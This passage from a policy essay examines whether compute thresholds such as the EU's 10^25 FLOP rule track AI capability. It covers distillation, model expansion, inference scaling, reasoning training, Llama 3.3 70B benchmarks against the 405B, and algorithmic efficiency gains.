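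Meta has already done something similar, though there's no sign that it was trying to avoid the law. It trained two smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation from the much larger Behemoth, which took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above the EU threshold. Meta published the smaller models' weights in April 2025, when it had not released Behemoth. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, and Meta trained them on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both well below the threshold.

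#### Model expansion

A developer can also copy a trained model's weights into part of a larger network and then train the whole network, which learns faster than it would from scratch. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, expanded models needed about half as much compute to match models trained from scratch.

European rules already address part of this by requiring developers who build on existing weights to count the compute that went into them. A developer that expands Llama 3 70B therefore starts at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and can add only 3.7 × 10²⁴ before reaching the 10²⁵ threshold. The rules still don't cover expanded models that stay below the threshold but perform like ordinary models above it. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ for expanded models would address this, but it would have the odd result of covering even a slight expansion of Llama 3 70B without covering the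 original model.

#### More compute per answer

A user can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or let it reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. Performance then usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming, where much more inference compute can keep improving results. Answers in those subjects are often easy to check, and repeated attempts help little if nobody can tell which answer is right.

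They propose converting the extra inference into training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally needs around 10¹¹ per request. If its developer spends a thousand times as much, the regulator would multiply the training compute by a hundred and treat the model as one trained with 10²⁶. (Their own example goes from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ and calls this three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

This could work for a company that runs its model as a service and controls how much inference it runs per request. With open weights, users control this themselves, in private, after the model is released. A laptop that runs Llama 3 8B at 25 tokens per second can generate a thousand 500-token answers in under six hours. Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that heavy inference may be too expensive for companies to use as a way around the law, since they would pay the extra cost on every request. That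 reasoning doesn't apply to someone who has only one hard problem to solve and can leave a computer running overnight.

Users can also combine models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models read and improve on each other's answers. Together, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat quality, though each had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The researchers hadn't trained anything new, so a regulator would have had no new training compute to count.

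### Training models to reason

Reasoning training has weakened the link between compute and ability more than any of these techniques. In this form of post-training, a model practises difficult problems and learns to work through them step by step, usually with reinforcement learning. An essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1 model, which had this training and was run at its highest effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, they scored 50 and 95 per cent.

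Epoch thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Both the percentage and the assumption that o1 started from GPT-4o are guesses, because OpenAI has not published the details. Part of o1's gain comes from the fact that it takes longer on each answer.

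DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because Epoch can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. It scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

If an outside company had trained another developer's open model on this scale, it would have greatly improved the model's mathematical ability without meeting the Commission's indicative criterion for becoming its provider, because a fifth is below the criterion's threshold of a third. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the criterion is only indicative, but the company would have had little warning. Under the 15 per cent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, this training would have counted.

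Epoch also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace can't last long, because reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within half a year and then be limited by how many chips a company has. As reasoning training's share of the total grows, a cumulative count like the EU's will include more compute for the same model, and some models that now stay below the threshold will exceed it. But the count weights every operation equally, and Epoch's main point is that some operations add much more ability than others.

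### Would a ban on the 405B remove what it can do?

Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, four and a half months after the 405B. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixth of the 405B's total and below the EU's threshold. The *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page in Microsoft's model catalogue reproduces the benchmark scores.

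| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU Pro | Harder knowledge and reasoning | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

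The newer 70B beats the 405B on half of these tests, though its lead on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198. It scored nine points higher than the previous 70B in mathematics but no higher in general knowledge, where the 405B still leads. The two 70B models were trained on about the same amount of text, so most of the improvement probably came from better post-training.

A ban on models above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have removed the 405B but left most users with a substitute that was easier to run. Within hours of the new model's release, Willison (2024), in *6th December 2024*, noted a 43-gigabyte compressed version and hoped to run it on his 64-gigabyte laptop, which is far too small for the 405B.

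Four and a half months may be unusually fast, since Meta had trained both models and could use everything it had learned from the 405B. These tests also don't measure anything a government would ban a model for. If the 405B could help with an attack because it had learned some obscure fact, the smaller model might not be able to replace it.

### Small models catching up

Developers of small open models have deliberately trained them on more text than is compute-efficient. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than its scaling laws recommended for their compute budgets. The 8B model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for the 405B model. Training a larger model would reach the same loss with less compute, but the extra training produces a better model that people can run on ordinary computers.

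The European Commission's guidelines list eight small models without naming them. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the 405B model, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the lower European threshold.

Such models can now beat the 405B on some tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model released in August 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that it scored about 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while Meta reported 49 per cent for the 405B. The comparison favours gpt-oss-20b because it reasons at length before answering, though users may not mind the wait. Based on the chip-hours OpenAI reported, its training compute was probably below 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with 9 or 20 billion parameters can't store as many facts as one with 405 billion, so the 405B may well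 still do better on questions that depend on recalling facts.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming chip match the performance of the best models within about a year. Small models may be tuned more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the real delay is longer.

### How quickly the same performance gets cheaper

Newer models can stay below the threshold partly because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (95 per cent interval: 5 to 14 months).

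At this rate, someone could train a model as good as the 405B with less than 10²⁵ FLOP about 15 months after its release. That is the time it takes for the required compute to fall by a factor of 3.8, or 1.9 halvings. The interval gives a range of 10 to 27 months. By December 2026, 29 months after the release, training an equally good model would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the central rate and 9 × 10²⁴ even at the slowest.

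The estimate concerns how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what reasoning training adds. It's also an average over a decade, and the rate may not have held since 2023. The early 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which used 6 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, suggest that it hasn't slowed much.

A regulator could try to keep up by halving the threshold every eight months. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024 would by now have fallen to about 8 × 10²³, just above the compute used to train the original Llama 3 8B. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10²³ at the end of 2024, and the regulator would soon have to deal with most of them. Epoch AI says periodic updates might be enough if only pre-training were improving, but nobody understands well how the newer methods convert compute into ability, or how they interact.

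### How much time a threshold can buy

Even so, Epoch expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend", as the Transformer essay also argued. If so, a threshold set near the largest training runs can give a government some time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first one that anybody can download or train cheaply, though Epoch doesn't estimate how long.

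The evidence suggests that models below the threshold lag those above it by several months to a year. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus both put the lag of open-weight models at under a year. Epoch estimates a lag of about a year for models that run on gaming chips, and Meta needed less than five months to get most of the 405B's performance into a model below the threshold. Only the estimate based on algorithmic progress alone is clearly longer. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it takes a little over two years to fall tenfold, but developers can also use distillation and reasoning training, so they are unlikely to need that long.

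These delays are averages over general tests, and a particular ability could spread faster or slower. They were also measured while large models were helping to train small ones. If a cap stopped large training runs everywhere, there would be no new large models to distil from, and small models might improve more slowly than they do now. But researchers who could no longer build larger models would probably put more effort into efficiency, which would speed up that improvement. To prevent this, MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on more efficient training as well as the training runs themselves.

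A trigger gives the government notice but doesn't itself delay anything. The notice is useful only if someone then tests the model, withholds its weights or prepares for what will follow. Notice at the start of a training run lengthens the warning, by at least 67 days for the 405B, but for most of that time the government would have known very little about what the model could do.
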